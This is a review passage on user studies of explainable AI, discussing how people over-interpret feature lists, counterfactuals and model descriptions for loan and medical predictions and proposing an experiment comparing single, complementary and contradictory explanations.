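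This experiment doesn't test explanatory pluralism directly. The arguments concerned whether an answer to an exam problem was correct, not how the model had produced it. A model can reach a correct answer by a bad method, so an argument for the answer and an argument against it are not two explanations of the model's behaviour. The study also had no group that saw only an argument against the answer, so the benefit of the two-sided version may have come from the criticism alone.

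### What people read into an explanation

A single explanation can mislead people even if it is true and they understand it. Xuan and colleagues studied this with 200 adults, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four types of explanation in random order, each for a different medical prediction, and judged two statements about each. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so participants had to recognise when they couldn't tell.

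How well participants understood the information an explanation did contain varied a lot by type. They were right 85% of the time with a chart of how two features affected the prediction, and 68% of the time with a list of the most important features overall. The figure was 53% for a counterfactual, which describes a change that would alter the prediction, and 50% for a description of the whole model.

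People did much worse at recognising what they couldn't learn from an explanation. Even with counterfactuals, which gave the best result, only 39% answered correctly. In the bank's case, the corresponding mistake would be to conclude from "another £1,334 in savings would have secured the loan" that savings were the most important factor. People shown the overall list of features tended to assume that it also described the particular patient. Those who made such mistakes were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

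Xuan and colleagues conclude that easier-to-understand explanations are also more misleading, but their evidence is mixed. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than the chart and the list, and people over-interpreted them less. But the description of the whole model was just as hard to understand as the counterfactuals, and in the main statistical analysis it wasn't significantly less misleading than the chart or the list. Participants who were better at understanding the information in explanations weren't significantly better or worse at recognising what information was missing.

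There is stronger evidence that people fill gaps in an explanation without noticing. A complementary explanation might help by filling a gap with accurate information. If the bank's letter also stated how many points the applicant received for each feature, she would have less reason to guess which mattered most. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding complementary explanations, but they didn't test either recommendation. Participants saw each explanation separately and couldn't go back to compare them.

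The most direct evidence that several explanations help comes from an experiment by Clara Bove and colleagues, which Xuan and colleagues summarise. People who saw several counterfactual examples scored higher on an objective measure of understanding and were more satisfied. Such examples are normally complementary, so the result supports showing people several routes to a different decision, but it offers little evidence about cases where two explanations can't both be true.

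In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests. They compared decisions made with no assistance, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction plus one of four styles of explanation: similar examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. Explanations based on features didn't make people more accurate than the other kinds of AI assistance did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also led people to rely on it more and reduced their mental effort.

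Cau and Spano reasonably suggest combining explanation styles so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. But they compared the styles separately, so their study doesn't show how well a combination would work. Combining feature attributions with counterfactuals could improve accuracy, or the extra reading could cancel out the reduction in effort.

There is even less evidence about contradictory explanations. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025) found people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its responses contained inconsistencies. This suggests that hiding contradictions can do harm, as critics of sanitised explanations would expect. But those inconsistencies arose in answers to general-knowledge questions, where a contradiction suggests the answer may be wrong. Explanations based on two different circuits can conflict even when the model's answer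 is correct, and a reader who took the conflict as a warning about the answer would be misled.

No experiment appears to have compared giving people one explanation of a model's decision, two complementary explanations, or two contradictory ones. Researchers could run one using the case of the bank's refused applicant. They would keep the model, the decision and the length of the letter the same, and plant an error in her records for some participants. They could then measure how many participants found the error and how well they predicted the model's decision after a change in the data. An extra group could see the contradictory explanations with a note on the settings used to produce each, which would test whether disclosure helps people or only protects the bank.
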